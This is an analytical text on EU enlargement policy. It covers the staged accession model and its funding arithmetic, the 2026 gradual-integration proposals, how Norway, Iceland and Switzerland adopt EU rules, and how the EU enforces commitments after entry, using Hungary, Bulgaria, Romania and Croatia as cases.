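| 1. Intermediate pre-accession | Average of 3 in every cluster | 50% | 35–40% | Speaks at selected meetings, no vote |
| 2. Advanced pre-accession | Average of 4 in every cluster | 75% | 55–60% | Speaks in all policy areas, no vote |
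| 3. New member state | 5 in every chapter, apart from agreed transitional periods | 100% | 100% | Full seat and majority votes, but no veto for up to ten years |
| 4. Conventional membership | Keeps up the same level | 100% | 100% | All rights |

A candidate with a healthy economy could average 3 in the fundamentals cluster even if its courts were still rated 2. The 2023 version therefore requires every chapter and policy area in that cluster to reach the minimum separately. In the other clusters an average is enough, so that a small administration can decide what to work on first.

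When Mihajlović and colleagues applied their test in 2023, none of the six Western Balkan countries qualified even for Stage 1. Montenegro, North Macedonia and Serbia averaged close to 3 in most clusters, while Bosnia and Kosovo averaged about 2 or below in all of them. Even the front-runners would therefore have had to improve before receiving the early rewards, though by an amount they could plausibly manage in a few years.

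The Commission did not grade how prepared candidates were on the functioning of democratic institutions, so CEP had to derive its own scores from outside indicators. This gap was awkward because the model was meant to pay for democracy first.

### A seat without a vote

The 2021 version of the model let candidates sit in on selected meetings in Stage 1 and speak in Stage 2. The Council's legal service has since advised that no country can be a full observer before it signs its accession treaty. In the revised model, ministers would invite a candidate for a particular agenda item, hear its views and ask it to leave once they had discussed that item. The candidate could speak in both stages, since it would be invited to give its views.

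In Stage 1, a candidate country would attend meetings on subjects where it already scores 4, and in Stage 2 it could take part across all EU policy. Being invited to one meeting would not entitle it to attend the next, so the EU could easily withdraw this benefit.

A minister from a candidate country who attends EU meetings learns how the EU works and appears on television beside the German chancellor or the French president. That has some value to a government that wants to join anyway, but I doubt it would persuade a prime minister to accept prosecutors who might investigate the cabinet.

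Candidates might gain more from facing fewer vetoes. Emerson and colleagues wanted to keep unanimity for moves from one stage to the next and drop it for the small steps in between. In the 2023 version, member states would endorse the model once, and the EU institutions could then decide on entry to Stages 1 and 2 within their existing powers. No parliament would have to ratify anything until Stage 3, when the country signs its accession treaty. That makes the early rewards more credible than membership, as the calculation above requires.

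### Reversal and the price of a grade

If a candidate stagnated for long or slid back on the fundamentals, the EU would freeze or withdraw money it had not yet committed. Mihajlović and colleagues suggest letting the Commission make that decision based on its own reports, after informing the Council and considering its comments. A penalty would then not need the votes of all 27 member states. It would, however, depend heavily on the Commission, which they criticise in the same paper for being reluctant to penalise anyone.

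The model would also put the Commission under more pressure. As a member, Serbia would receive about €2.17 billion a year before its own contributions. Moving from 40% to 60% of that would be worth about €430 million a year, more than twice its whole pre-accession aid at the time. That money would depend on whether Commission officials wrote "moderately prepared" or "good level of preparation", so Serbia and the member states that support it would lobby over the wording. Emerson and colleagues want civil society groups to monitor and check the grades, which would help, but these groups can't force the Commission to lower a score.

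### Why the revised model pays less in the middle

Under the original funding shares of 50%, 75% and 100%, countries would have completed the hardest reforms and then received slightly less money, after contributions, than before. The 2021 version had not allowed for the fact that from Stage 3 a country pays into the EU budget like any other member. For all six countries together, a member's funds would come to €5.07 billion a year and their contributions to about €1.3 billion. In Stage 2 they would have received 75% of the funds, or €3.80 billion, and paid nothing. As members they would have been left with €3.76 billion.

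People consulted on the model worried that a candidate might settle in Stage 2, with comfortable funding and no pressure to finish. The revised paper offers three alternatives. The table shows the region's funding net of contributions under each, calculated from the paper's percentages.

| Scheme | Stage 1 (€ billion a year) | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 version | 2.5 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
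| Variant A: lower early funding | 1.8 | 2.8 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| Variant B: half contributions in Stage 3 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 4.4 | 3.8 |
| Variant C: small contributions from Stage 1 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 3.8 | 3.8 |

(For variant B, Mihajlović and colleagues print 2.3 and 3.4 for the first two stages. Those figures do not match 40% and 60% of €5.07 billion, and are probably slips for 2.03 and 3.04.)

Mihajlović and colleagues regard variant B as the most advantageous for candidates, partly because the extra money compensates a new member for having no veto. Annual receipts also rise most at entry under this variant, by about €1.4 billion. They fall when the country reaches Stage 4, but it needs no incentive to make that move because the move is automatic.

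### What the EU has actually opened

The EU has given access one policy at a time. The Western Balkan countries belong to the Energy Community, the Transport Community and the European Common Aviation Area, which extend EU rules in those fields by treaty. Candidates can join some EU agencies and programmes individually, often with pre-accession aid covering part of the cost, and some have joined the EU's payment area for euro transfers. Since 1 January 2026 Ukrainians and Moldovans have used their mobile phones in the EU at the prices they pay at home, according to B.T.'s *EU-Kommissionen vil give kandidatlande gradvis adgang til EU-goder* (2026).

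Unlike a grant, cheap roaming is something voters notice and ministers can't spend, which may build support for joining. It is also hard to withdraw, because if a government weakened a court, the penalty would fall on phone users rather than the officials responsible.

Mihajlović and colleagues think this kind of piecemeal access creates little incentive for difficult reforms. The EU has usually offered it to the whole Western Balkans at once, so countries that are behind on reform get it along with those that are ahead, and the EU has not systematically tied it to democracy or the rule of law. The Commission had even asked candidates which programmes they would like to join, without having a method for deciding which ones to admit.

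In June 2022, EU leaders had already asked for gradual integration that was "reversible and merit-based", but the Commission took more than four years to produce a general scheme. In June 2026, enlargement commissioner Marta Kos still expected the debate on Ukraine's entry to produce some form of partial integration before membership (European Pravda, *Марта Кос: Україна має інтегруватися до ЄС ще до членства, схема ще узгоджується*, 2026). Buldioski (2026), in *Enlargement Is Back, But Membership Is No Longer the Only Prize*, saw that month's summit with the Western Balkans in Tivat as a sign that such a shift was possible, though challenges remained.

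### Gradual integration in the 2026 proposals

On 6 October the Commission proposed opening parts of the single market to candidates in steps, with closer cooperation on energy, transport, digital technology and defence. Each country's access would depend on its progress towards membership and its readiness in the field concerned, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *EU proposes gradual integration for candidate countries*. The Commission said access would be conditional and reversible, and would neither replace membership nor offer a shortcut to it.

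The enlargement package of 4 November added a model for giving candidates gradual access to EU programmes and agencies. The Commission called it "coherent, strategic and predictable", according to The New Union Post's *The EU's idea behind the new model of gradual integration* (2026). The article reports that candidates gain access to more programmes as they meet the requirements of individual negotiating chapters. The Commission plans to begin talks with candidates about the model in the first quarter of 2027.

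This answers part of the criticism, because a country's own progress now decides what it gets. It would also protect the rule of law if a candidate had to close a chapter to unlock the programmes connected with it, since under the existing rules no chapter closes before the candidate meets the interim benchmarks on the rule of law. If adopting the relevant laws is enough, a government could gain research funds and energy links while its courts got worse. The staged accession model avoids this problem because a low score for the judiciary would hold up everything.

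The Commission's September draft would make market access depend on a candidate's support for EU foreign policy as well as on reform, according to h.ua's *Єврокомісія пропонує поступову інтеграцію для кандидатів* (2026). For sensitive sectors such as semiconductors, artificial intelligence and biotechnology, the candidate would have to coordinate its screening of foreign investment with the EU, control exports strictly and apply EU sanctions. The EU could withdraw access if a candidate broke these commitments or slid back on democracy. These demands are understandable, but they make access less clearly a reward for democracy. A candidate that applies EU sanctions but does poorly on court reform might reasonably expect some leniency.

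Partial access is a limited incentive for the frontrunners, because the Commission thinks Montenegro could join in 2028 and Albania in 2029, which would leave them only a year or two to benefit from it. It could matter more to countries with a long wait, and to Turkey, which the October proposals also cover. Turkey has no realistic prospect of joining at present, so partial access is about the only reward on offer, but to get it Turkey would have to improve its very low alignment with EU foreign policy.

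### Why a candidate might stop halfway

Early payments give a government more reason to start reforms but less reason to finish them. In the earlier example of a reward of 100 paid in four parts, the government has received three parts by year 7, so only the remaining 25 affects its decision to continue. Because that payment is three years away, it is worth about 18 to the government in year 7. If the remaining reforms cost 20, the government will stop, even if it is certain that the EU would admit it.

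If the EU had paid nothing early, the government would still have the whole 100 to gain, worth about 73. It would then finish the same reforms if it estimated its chance of admission at more than 0.27.

The timing of the painful reforms therefore matters a lot. If the original cost of 30 were spread evenly over the four steps, the last one would cost only 7.5 and the government would finish at any chance above about 0.41. Early payments therefore suit a process in which candidates tackle courts and corruption early. The staged accession model partly does this by requiring minimum scores on the fundamentals from Stage 1. But the last step still requires a 5 for the judiciary, and ministers may fear the move from decent courts to excellent ones most.

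The EU can also discourage governments from stalling by threatening to freeze the funds in Stages 1 and 2, which arrive every year. The 2023 version allows a freeze for prolonged stagnation as well as for backsliding. In the example, the threat would have to be worth only about 2 to the government to change its decision, but a threat from a Commission known to be reluctant to freeze funds might not be worth even that much.

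Membership also brings more than money. A country in Stage 2 has no vote, and its people are not EU citizens. Emerson and colleagues warn against opening the free movement of workers too early, because they fear excessive migration. A candidate facing the last step still lacks these benefits, so its voters may want to finish even if its finance ministry is satisfied with the funding.

### Can the members keep a country halfway?

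Candidates worry more about the opposite case, in which they are ready to move on and the members are not. Three decades in a customs union with the EU have not brought Turkey closer to joining. European companies already have much of the access they wanted to its market, so their governments have less reason to face the political trouble of admitting it.

The first version of Emerson and colleagues' model had a similar gap. A country could move from Stage 3 to Stage 4 only after the EU had worked out how to function with more members, so it could have waited indefinitely. The 2023 version sets a limit of ten years, after which the new member gains its veto automatically. This is a real improvement, but it doesn't help a country in Stage 2, which still needs every member to ratify an accession treaty before it can enter Stage 3. The model therefore doesn't guarantee that a candidate will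 ever become a member.

The same doubt applies to associate membership, a status short of full entry. Germany suggested it for Ukraine in 2026, and President Volodymyr Zelenskyy rejected it. The label guarantees little by itself. The New Union Post described the "associate membership" discussed with Canada that October as only an informal name for a stronger alliance.

Refusing a benefit that is available sooner can be rational. Suppose full membership is worth 100 to Ukraine and has a 0.7 chance of coming in four years. At an annual discount factor of 0.9, that prospect is worth about 46 today. Associate status worth 40, certain to arrive in two years, is worth about 32 today. If Ukraine could accept it and keep the same chance of gaining the remaining 60 later, the two together would be worth about 60 today, so accepting would be better. But if accepting relieved the pressure on reluctant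 members and cut the chance of full membership below about 0.34, Ukraine would do better to refuse.

Germany and Ukraine could therefore agree on what associate membership is worth and still disagree about the offer, because they expect different things to follow. A binding date for the next step would narrow that disagreement. But all 27 governments would have to agree to a date for full membership, and some may like an intermediate status because it commits them to nothing further.

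## How far do states follow EU rules without a path to membership?

The external incentives model attributes most of the EU's influence to the offer of membership. Countries without that offer help test this claim. The EU has asked neighbours such as Morocco and Azerbaijan to reform without promising that they could ever join, and this has done little to change their political systems. Norway, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Switzerland have chosen not to join, yet have adopted thousands of EU rules they had no vote on.

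### Action plans and "more for more"

The EU launched the European Neighbourhood Policy in 2004, the year of its largest enlargement, for the countries that now lay just outside its borders. It offered 16 of them aid, trade and easier travel in return for reform. Romano Prodi, the Commission president at the time, described the offer as "everything but institutions". The 16 included Ukraine and Moldova, long before they became candidates. Russia declined to take part.

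Twelve of the 16 governments agreed action plans with the EU, the first of them in 2005. An action plan listed reforms for the next three to five years, from independent courts to customs procedures, and the Commission reported regularly on progress. This looked much like accession, but the plans had no legal force and each government could bargain over what went into its own. The EU also did not tie particular rewards to particular reforms, so a president who held a fair election could not know whether the EU would respond with a trade deal, a grant or praise in the next report.

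In 2010 the EU was discussing closer ties with Tunisia's authoritarian government, which protesters overthrew in January 2011. That May the EU promised "more for more", meaning neighbours that went further towards democracy would get more money, better market access and easier travel. It would judge them on criteria such as free elections, free speech, independent courts and civilian control of the army.

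The extra money was modest. The main programme for the southern neighbours began with €350 million over two years, on top of ordinary aid, for a region of well over 100 million people. After Egypt's army removed an elected president in July 2013, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Kuwait promised the new rulers $12 billion within about a week. The EU could hardly influence them by withholding its own aid.

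### What the neighbourhood policy achieved

*Europeanization beyond Europe* (Schimmelfennig 2012) reviewed research on the EU's influence over countries with no prospect of joining. Schimmelfennig thought such influence was most likely under the neighbourhood policy, because it dealt with nearby countries, covered many subjects and openly aimed to extend EU law to non-members, but his overall conclusion was "one of low consistency and impact". The 2015 edition reached the same conclusion after four years of "more for more", the EU's policy of offering more to neighbours that reformed more. In its own review that year, the EU conceded that incentives had helped governments that already wanted to reform but had not made others want to.

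In *The External Incentives Model Embedded* (2024), Buscaneanu and Li tested the model on Armenia, Azerbaijan, Georgia, Moldova and Ukraine. They separated two kinds of cost that earlier work tended to combine. Regulatory costs come from adopting and applying EU rules, for example when a dairy has to buy new equipment. Domestic transformation costs come from changing how a country is governed, and fall heavily on rulers who might lose elections or control of the courts.

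Using case comparisons and panel data, Buscaneanu and Li found that countries with higher transformation costs were less democratic, and that democracy tended to take firmer hold where the benefits of change outweighed the costs. Their analysis also took account of domestic conditions and other outside influences. The findings support the external incentives model beyond the candidate countries it was built on. But five countries are a small sample, and cause and effect are hard to separate, because a ruler's control of the courts gives the ruler more to lose from democracy and also makes the country less democratic to begin with.

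The EU has little leverage over Azerbaijan. The same family has governed the country since 1993, and oil and gas exports reduce its need for European aid. Schimmelfennig argues that the EU's conditions are credible only if the EU needs an agreement less than its partner does. In July 2022, after Russia cut gas supplies, the Commission signed a deal to double gas imports from Azerbaijan, which left the EU badly placed to insist on fair elections. Armenia wanted closer ties with the EU and finished negotiating an association agreement in 2013. But it depended on Russia for its security, and that September it announced that it would join a Russian-led customs union instead.

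Visa-free travel was a more effective reward. The EU gave Moldova a specific list of requirements, including a law against discrimination. The Orthodox Church fiercely opposed the law because it protected gay employees, but parliament passed it in May 2012, and Moldovans gained visa-free travel two years later. The law was unpopular, but it did not weaken the government's hold on power. The anti-terrorism reform that Turkey refused to make for the same reward might have done so. A clear and fairly quick reward can therefore persuade states to follow EU rules without the prospect of membership, at least when the reform does not threaten their rulers' position.

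### Why technical rules spread further than democratic ones

A Moroccan company that sells fish in Spain must meet EU hygiene rules regardless of who governs Morocco. Schimmelfennig (2010), in *Europeanisation Beyond the Member States*, calls this externalisation, in which outsiders adopt EU rules because ignoring them would be expensive, even if the EU has demanded nothing of their government. He expects it to work best where the EU market is large and the rules are binding and centrally made.

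Hygiene rules fit that description well. They are written down and much the same in all 27 member states, and inspectors can turn away a shipment that breaks them. The exporter pays for the new equipment and earns the money back from sales. The EU has no comparable rulebook for elections, and inspectors don't reject shipments over election fraud. Fair elections also depend on the permission of the people most likely to lose by them.

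Governments can adopt a good deal of EU law and stay as authoritarian as before. Morocco's king kept his dominant role in politics after the country signed a 2006 aviation agreement with the EU, which committed it to EU rules on air safety and competition in return for much freer access for its airlines.

Schimmelfennig notes that since the mid-1990s the EU's general agreements with non-industrialised countries have contained a human rights clause, which lets the EU suspend cooperation over severe violations. But it has usually preferred to offer rewards. Suspending an agreement would also hurt European companies and could endanger cooperation on gas or migration.

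Technical rules also have limited reach, because they spread mainly through firms that export to the EU. A bakery that sells only in its own town gains nothing from following them.

### How an EU law reaches Norway

Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway belong to the single market through the European Economic Area (EEA) agreement, in force since 1994. It covers the free movement of goods, services, capital and people, and related subjects such as competition and state aid. It leaves out the EU's farm and fisheries policies, its customs union, its foreign policy and the euro. Even so, a committee appointed by the Norwegian government estimated in 2012 that Norway had taken on about three quarters of EU law, through the EEA and other agreements.

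For example, a 2008 EU directive opened the delivery of light letters to competition. In Norway, the state-owned post office had a monopoly on delivering them.

1. While the Commission prepares a law, experts from the three countries can sit on its advisory groups and send comments. They have no vote when the Council and the European Parliament decide.
2. Once the EU has adopted the law, the three governments examine whether it falls under the EEA agreement and whether they need any adaptations.
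3. The EEA Joint Committee, where EU officials meet the three countries' representatives, adds the law to an annex of the agreement. The three must speak with one voice, so one refusal stops the law for all of them.
4. Each country then changes its own legislation where necessary, after its parliament has approved the decision if the constitution requires that.

The EFTA Surveillance Authority, not the Commission, enforces the rules in the three countries. It is named after the European Free Trade Association, to which they and Switzerland belong. The Authority investigates complaints and can take a government to the EFTA Court, which has one judge from each of the three. Unlike the EU's Court of Justice, the EFTA Court cannot fine a government that ignores its judgments.

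### What does it cost to refuse?

In 2011 Norway's Labour Party voted against the postal directive at its congress, and the Labour-led government told the EU that it would not accept the directive. This was the first time an EEA country had formally refused a law.

The agreement gives the two sides six months to find a solution. If they fail, the part of the agreement that the law affects is provisionally suspended after another six months, unless the Joint Committee decides otherwise. A new Norwegian government withdrew the refusal in late 2013, and no part of the agreement has ever been suspended in this way.

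A government thinking of refusing an EU law has to weigh the law's burden against a possible loss of market access, without knowing how much access the EU would take away. Refusing a postal law, for example, could also put telecommunications access at risk, because the same annex covers both. If a suspension would harm Norway 20 times as much as the law, refusing makes sense only if the chance of suspension is below 5%. A government could easily put the chance higher than that, even though the EU has never suspended any part of the agreement. Quiet delay is much less risky, and a backlog of EU laws is usually waiting to enter the agreement.

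Arguments over adopting EU rules can still bring down a coalition. In January 2025 Norway's Centre Party left the government because Labour wanted to adopt three EU energy directives.

### Switzerland's bilateral agreements

Swiss voters rejected EEA membership by 50.3% to 49.7% in December 1992. Switzerland has since built up more than 100 agreements with the EU. The most important package dates from 1999 and consists of seven agreements, on subjects including free movement, transport and public procurement. If either side ends one, all seven lapse.

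Most of Switzerland's agreements with the EU do not change automatically when EU law does. A joint committee has to update them, and no court can settle disputes between the two sides. The EU therefore pressed for a framework covering updates, disputes and state aid. Switzerland ended the talks in May 2021, amid domestic opposition over wage protection and EU citizens' access to welfare.

The EU never cancelled its existing agreements with Switzerland in response, but it stopped updating some of them. Swiss makers of medical devices lost their automatic access to the EU market on the day the talks ended, because the EU had new rules for such devices and had not updated the agreement that recognised Swiss certificates. The EU also shut Switzerland out of full participation in its research programme for several years. Switzerland had kept its right to refuse, but no treaty had set out beforehand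 what would happen if it did.

Switzerland and the EU agreed on the substance of a new package, Bilaterals III, in December 2024. For the main single market agreements, Switzerland would commit to adopting relevant new EU law continuously, an arrangement called dynamic adoption. Swiss experts would help to shape proposals without voting on them. The Swiss parliament and voters could still reject any update, but the EU could then take countermeasures in the same agreement or another single market agreement. An arbitration tribunal would judge whether the countermeasures were proportionate. If a dispute depended on the meaning of EU law, the tribunal would have to ask the EU's Court of Justice for an interpretation and accept it.

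| Arrangement | How a new EU rule takes effect | Who checks compliance | What can follow a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU membership | It binds the country, which had a vote on it | The Commission and the Court of Justice | Fines |
| EEA | The Joint Committee adds it to the agreement | The EFTA Surveillance Authority and EFTA Court | Suspension of the affected part |
| Switzerland's present agreements | Both sides agree to an update | Mostly Swiss authorities | No set penalty, but agreements go out of date |
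| Switzerland's new package | Switzerland undertakes to adopt it but can refuse | Mostly Swiss authorities, with arbitration of disputes | Proportionate countermeasures |
| Neighbourhood action plan | The government chooses to adopt it | The Commission, through its reports | Less aid or slower progress towards a trade deal |

The package would make the consequences of refusal more predictable for Switzerland than they were in 2021, because a tribunal could strike down an excessive EU response. Switzerland would also have to refuse openly, whereas until now it could leave an update pending.

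### Where the Swiss package stands in December 2026

The European Parliament approved the package on 25 November by 584 votes to 13, with 60 abstentions, according to Le News' *European Parliament approves new deal with Switzerland* (2026). A far-right group opposed the package's provisions on dynamic adoption of EU law and dispute settlement. A spokesman for The Left attributed the group's abstentions to fears that Switzerland would be drawn into the EU's geostrategic orbit.

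Approval is much less certain in Switzerland. The upper house, the Council of States, backed the package in principle by 29 votes to 15 in September, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss Senate gives clear backing to EU treaty package* (2026). Le News' *Switzerland’s upper house puts its stamp on the EU deal* (2026) describes several changes that the EU may not like. One would bar EU citizens who are unemployed or on social assistance from applying for a new permanent residence status. The Swiss government warned that a blanket ban on welfare recipients would breach the agreement on free movement. The chamber also approved 3.3 billion Swiss francs for poorer parts of the EU and related projects, payable between 2030 and 2036 if the package takes effect.

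The Swiss lower house, the National Council, starts six days of debate on the package of agreements with the EU on Monday, 7 December, according to RFJ's *Le National empoigne à son tour le paquet d'accords avec l'UE* (2026). The type of referendum will be one of the main disputes. The government wants an optional one, which opponents could trigger with 50,000 signatures and would need only a majority of voters to pass. The upper house wants a mandatory one, which would also need a majority of cantons. Le News' *Swiss parliament split over how to put EU deals to a vote* (2026) reports that one lower-house committee backed the mandatory version by 14 votes to 11, and another backed the optional version by 15 to 10.

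Requiring a majority of cantons as well as voters could decide the outcome, because small rural cantons count as much as Zurich and have often been more sceptical of the EU. In 1992 Swiss voters rejected joining the European Economic Area by less than one percentage point, but the cantons rejected it by 16 to 7. The upper house has also not yet debated the electricity agreement.

### Why do rich democracies accept rules without a vote?

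The compliance inequality explains much of Norway's compliance. Norway already has the market access it gets in return for following the rules, so it has no long wait and little doubt about whether the EU will deliver. The rules are mostly technical and do not threaten anyone's control of the courts or elections. For a stable democracy with competent officials, the burden of one more directive on product safety is small compared with the value of selling freely to 450 million people.

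These countries also keep control of the policies their voters care about most. Norway and Iceland run their own fisheries, and Switzerland sets its own farm and trade policy. Their governments and larger companies have often been keener on EU membership than their voters, and the EEA and Switzerland's bilateral agreements give them access to much of the single market without having to win a referendum on joining.

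By staying outside the EU, Iceland gives up little weight in qualified-majority votes, since its 400,000 people are less than 0.1% of the EU's population, but it also gives up a veto wherever the Council decides unanimously. As a member, it would have six seats in the European Parliament, the treaty minimum. That is about one for every 67,000 people, compared with about one for every 870,000 in Germany. Opponents of membership argued before August's referendum that Iceland would hardly be heard in such a large parliament (ABC News, *Icelandic voters reject a proposal to restart negotiations*, 2026). They have a point, but outside the EU Iceland has no seats at all.

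### How stable is rule-taking?

Austria, Finland and Sweden followed EEA rules without a vote for only a year before they joined the EU. They had already applied for membership, and they preferred to vote on the rules they would have to follow. Britain, which is far larger than any of the EEA's current non-EU members, rejected the arrangement after it left the EU, partly to avoid taking rules from others and partly over free movement. So rule-taking has lasted mainly in small countries, and it probably suits them better, since they would have little influence over most laws even with a vote.

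Following EU rules without membership has survived repeated challenges in Norway and Switzerland. Norwegians voted against EU membership in 1972 and 1994, and the EEA has been in force for more than 30 years. In June 2026 Swiss voters rejected a proposal to cap the population at ten million (Romy and Pisani, 2026, *Swiss vote eases pressure, but EU agreements remain uncertain*). The cap could have forced Switzerland to end its free movement agreement with the EU, and with it the other six agreements of 1999.

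Most recently, Iceland voted in August not to reopen accession talks, with only Reykjavik in favour. The government had brought the referendum forward after US president Donald Trump repeatedly said "Iceland" by mistake when speaking about his wish to control Greenland. Supporters of talks hoped for more protection from European neighbours and for lower inflation and interest rates. ABC News reports that opponents focused on fishing and on Iceland's existing access to the single market and passport-free travel.

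Partial access thus helped to defeat full membership, even though Iceland had recently seen the drawbacks of being outside the EU. In November 2025 the EU restricted imports of ferroalloys, metals used in steelmaking, including those from Norway and Iceland. Member governments approved the measure in a vote that neither country could take part in.

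## How does the EU hold new members to their promises after they join?

A candidate that drops a promised reform may never get into the EU, but the other members cannot expel a country that drops one after joining. That country also sits in the Council, where it can veto some of the decisions the others care about most.

The compliance inequality shows roughly how much leverage the EU loses once a country joins. Before entry, a government that refuses to reform risks the whole value of membership. Afterwards it risks only what the EU can take back. Suppose membership is worth 100 and the EU can withhold a fifth of that, mostly in money. If the government sees a 50% chance of losing that fifth, keeping its promise protects an expected 10, which is less than the cost of 30 in the earlier examples.

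New members are most likely to break their promises on democracy, because independent courts and free media can threaten a ruling party for as long as it governs.

### Hungary from 2010 to 2026

Hungary joined the EU in 2004. Six years later Viktor Orbán's party won two thirds of the seats in parliament, enough to rewrite the constitution without votes from other parties. In 2012 his government cut the retirement age for judges from 70 to 62, which forced about 270 of them to retire. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in November that this was unlawful age discrimination, but by then the government had filled many of the posts.

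Freedom House's score for Hungary fell from 76 out of 100 in its 2017 edition to 65 in 2025. In 2019 Hungary became the first EU member the organisation rated "partly free". V-Dem, a research institute at the University of Gothenburg, classes Hungary from 2018 as an electoral autocracy, a country that holds elections that are not free and fair enough for it to be a democracy.

Article 7 of the Treaty on European Union provides a penalty for members that breach EU values. Four fifths of the member states can declare a clear risk of a serious breach. If the leaders of all the other member states then agree that a serious and persistent breach exists, ministers can suspend the accused country's voting rights. The European Parliament started the procedure against Hungary in September 2018. Ministers held hearings for years but never voted even on the first step, declaring a risk.

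The unanimity rule explains much of this. Liboreiro writes in *Five EU countries push tougher safeguards for future members* that unanimity proved impossible to reach for either Hungary or Poland. The Commission had started the same procedure against Poland in December 2017, and the two governments promised to protect each other. A vote on the first step would have angered Hungary without making a penalty more likely.

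Withholding money was easier, because ministers could do it by qualified majority. In December 2022 they suspended €6.3 billion for Hungary under a regulation that protects the EU budget, and the Commission held back more under other rules. A year later the Commission released €10.2 billion, one day before EU leaders were due to decide on accession talks with Ukraine, which Orbán had threatened to block. The Commission said Hungary had carried out the judicial reforms it had asked for. The European Parliament suspected that the Commission had released the money in exchange for Orbán's cooperation on Ukraine, and sued it.

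The EU was still withholding about €18 billion from Hungary in 2025, nearly 9% of the country's annual output, but this did not make Orbán more cooperative. Early in 2026 he vetoed a €90 billion loan for Ukraine that he and the other EU leaders had already agreed on, which brought accusations of blackmail.

Orbán lost power in April 2026, after 16 years. The frozen EU money may have contributed, since the main opposition party had campaigned on getting it released, but voters also had many complaints unrelated to the EU. By then, the EU's penalties had cost his government a great deal of money without restoring the checks on its power.

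### Transitional periods

EU accession treaties have always included some tools for the years just after entry. The most common is the transitional period, a fixed time during which some of a new member's rights or duties do not yet apply.

The best-known transitional arrangement limited access to jobs in existing member states for workers from eight of the ten countries that joined in 2004 (Cyprus and Malta were exempt). For the first two years, each existing member could keep its own rules on who could take a job. It could extend them for three more years by notifying the Commission, and for a final two only if its labour market faced serious disturbance. Britain, Ireland and Sweden opened their labour markets at once, while Germany and Austria kept restrictions for all seven years.

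A study for the British government had forecast at most 13,000 net arrivals a year. Many times that number came, partly because Germany had limited access to its labor market. Such limits reassured German and Austrian voters, but they also redirected migrants to countries that had not used them.

New members received transitional periods too. Poland, for example, could restrict farmland purchases by foreigners for 12 years. But a transitional period ends on a date set in the treaty, however the country behaves, so it gives a government no reason to keep its courts independent.

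### The three safeguard clauses

Safeguard clauses depend on behaviour. European Western Balkans' *New safeguard mechanisms* (2026) describes three in Croatia's accession treaty. The first was a general economic clause for industries or regions that struggled to adjust. The second covered the internal market, and the third covered justice and home affairs, such as the recognition of court judgments. The treaties for the 2004 and 2007 entrants contained much the same clauses.

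*Towards a New Generation of Safeguard Clauses* (Subotić, 2026) examines the second and third safeguard clauses, which could penalise a new member for breaking its commitments. Their great advantage was that the Commission could use them on its own initiative or at a member state's reasoned request. It had to consult member governments but did not need their votes. Its measures could stay in place until the country fixed the problem.

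The Commission could activate the clauses only within three years of entry, and the treaties did not specify the penalties, so a government could not tell how much it stood to lose.

The Commission seldom used the safeguard clauses in accession treaties. In December 2006, days before Bulgaria joined, it found the country's aviation safety inadequate and decided to keep treating Bulgarian airlines as non-EU carriers after accession. Inspectors later found that safety had improved a lot, and the Commission lifted the measure in September 2008.

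Croatia tested the clauses in a more political dispute. Three days before it joined in 2013, its parliament changed the law on the European arrest warrant so that Croatia would not hand over people suspected of crimes committed before 7 August 2002. This protected a former Yugoslav intelligence chief whom Germany wanted over the murder of a dissident. The Commission's warnings had no effect, so in September it moved to freeze €120 million meant for Croatia's border preparations. Within about a week, Croatia agreed to change the law by January. Croatia extradited the man that month, and a Munich court later convicted him.

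Subotić rightly counts both cases as successes. In one, an aviation authority had to improve its inspections, and in the other, a parliament had to repeal one clause. Like the search for Gotovina, these were specific tasks with an obvious end point, so they don't show that a safeguard clause could make a government give up control of its courts.

### Bulgaria and Romania under monitoring

The EU admitted Bulgaria and Romania in January 2007 although their courts and anti-corruption work still fell short. Just before they joined, the Commission set up the Cooperation and Verification Mechanism. Under it, the Commission gave each country benchmarks on judicial reform and corruption, plus organised crime for Bulgaria, and regularly reported on their progress. If a country failed to meet its benchmarks, the Commission could let other members stop recognising its court judgments and arrest warrants.

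The mechanism lasted almost 17 years, until September 2023. Its enforcement power came from the safeguard clauses, which the Commission could activate only until the end of 2009 and never did. After that, the reports carried no penalty of their own.

In December 2010 France and Germany wrote that Bulgaria and Romania should not enter the Schengen area, where people cross borders without passport checks, until they had made progress on reform. The Commission always insisted that Schengen entry was separate from the mechanism for monitoring those reforms. Subotić cites experts who say the link considerably strengthened the incentive to reform, whereas many had thought the mechanism's own penalties "relatively inconsequential".

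The EU monitored Romania and Bulgaria in similar ways, but with different results. Romania's anti-corruption prosecutors won convictions against a former prime minister and many other senior politicians. In 2017 a new Romanian government issued a decree to decriminalise some abuses of office, withdrew it after huge protests, and removed the chief anti-corruption prosecutor the following year. Bulgaria convicted very few senior people. Both countries' Transparency International scores barely changed between 2012 and 2023, rising from 41 to 45 for Bulgaria and from 44 to 46 for Romania.

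The mechanism therefore seems to have helped prosecutors who were already willing to act, much as the prospect of membership helped Mečiar's opponents in Slovakia, but it could not create such prosecutors. Things might have been worse without it, but no comparable country joined unmonitored at the same time, so we cannot test that.

The EU concluded that it should do more before a country joins, so for Croatia it added a monitoring clause for the period between signing and joining. The Commission reported on Croatia's remaining commitments, and ministers could take "all appropriate measures" by qualified majority. In October 2012 the Commission still listed eight chapters that needed more work. Britain, the Netherlands and Germany read the Commission's reports closely before ratifying the treaty. By May 2013 Croatia had completed the last ten priority actions, and in June its parliament changed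 the arrest warrant law.

### The five-country paper of June 2026

In June Germany, France, the Netherlands, Belgium and Luxembourg circulated a three-page paper on what future accession treaties should contain. NL Times' *Dutch-led proposal urges phased EU benefits and longer transitions for new members* (2026) reported that the Netherlands drafted it. The five countries wanted to use a general template first for Montenegro and then adapt it for later treaties.

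European Western Balkans' *EU members propose improved accession treaties to uphold support for enlargement* (2026) quotes the paper at length. Its main proposals on democracy and the rule of law were:

- a "non-regression clause" that forbids a new member to slide back on EU values;
- an automatic response to a breach, or a possible one, such as a legal case, an inquiry into whether to cut funds, or a new safeguard clause;
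- a safeguard clause that lasts longer than three years and covers courts, democratic principles and media freedom;
- membership of the European Public Prosecutor's Office, which prosecutes fraud against the EU budget, as a condition of entry.

The Court of Justice held in 2021 that members may not reduce their protection of the rule of law after joining, so the non-regression clause would mainly add an automatic response to breaches. This matters because political reluctance has often delayed action.

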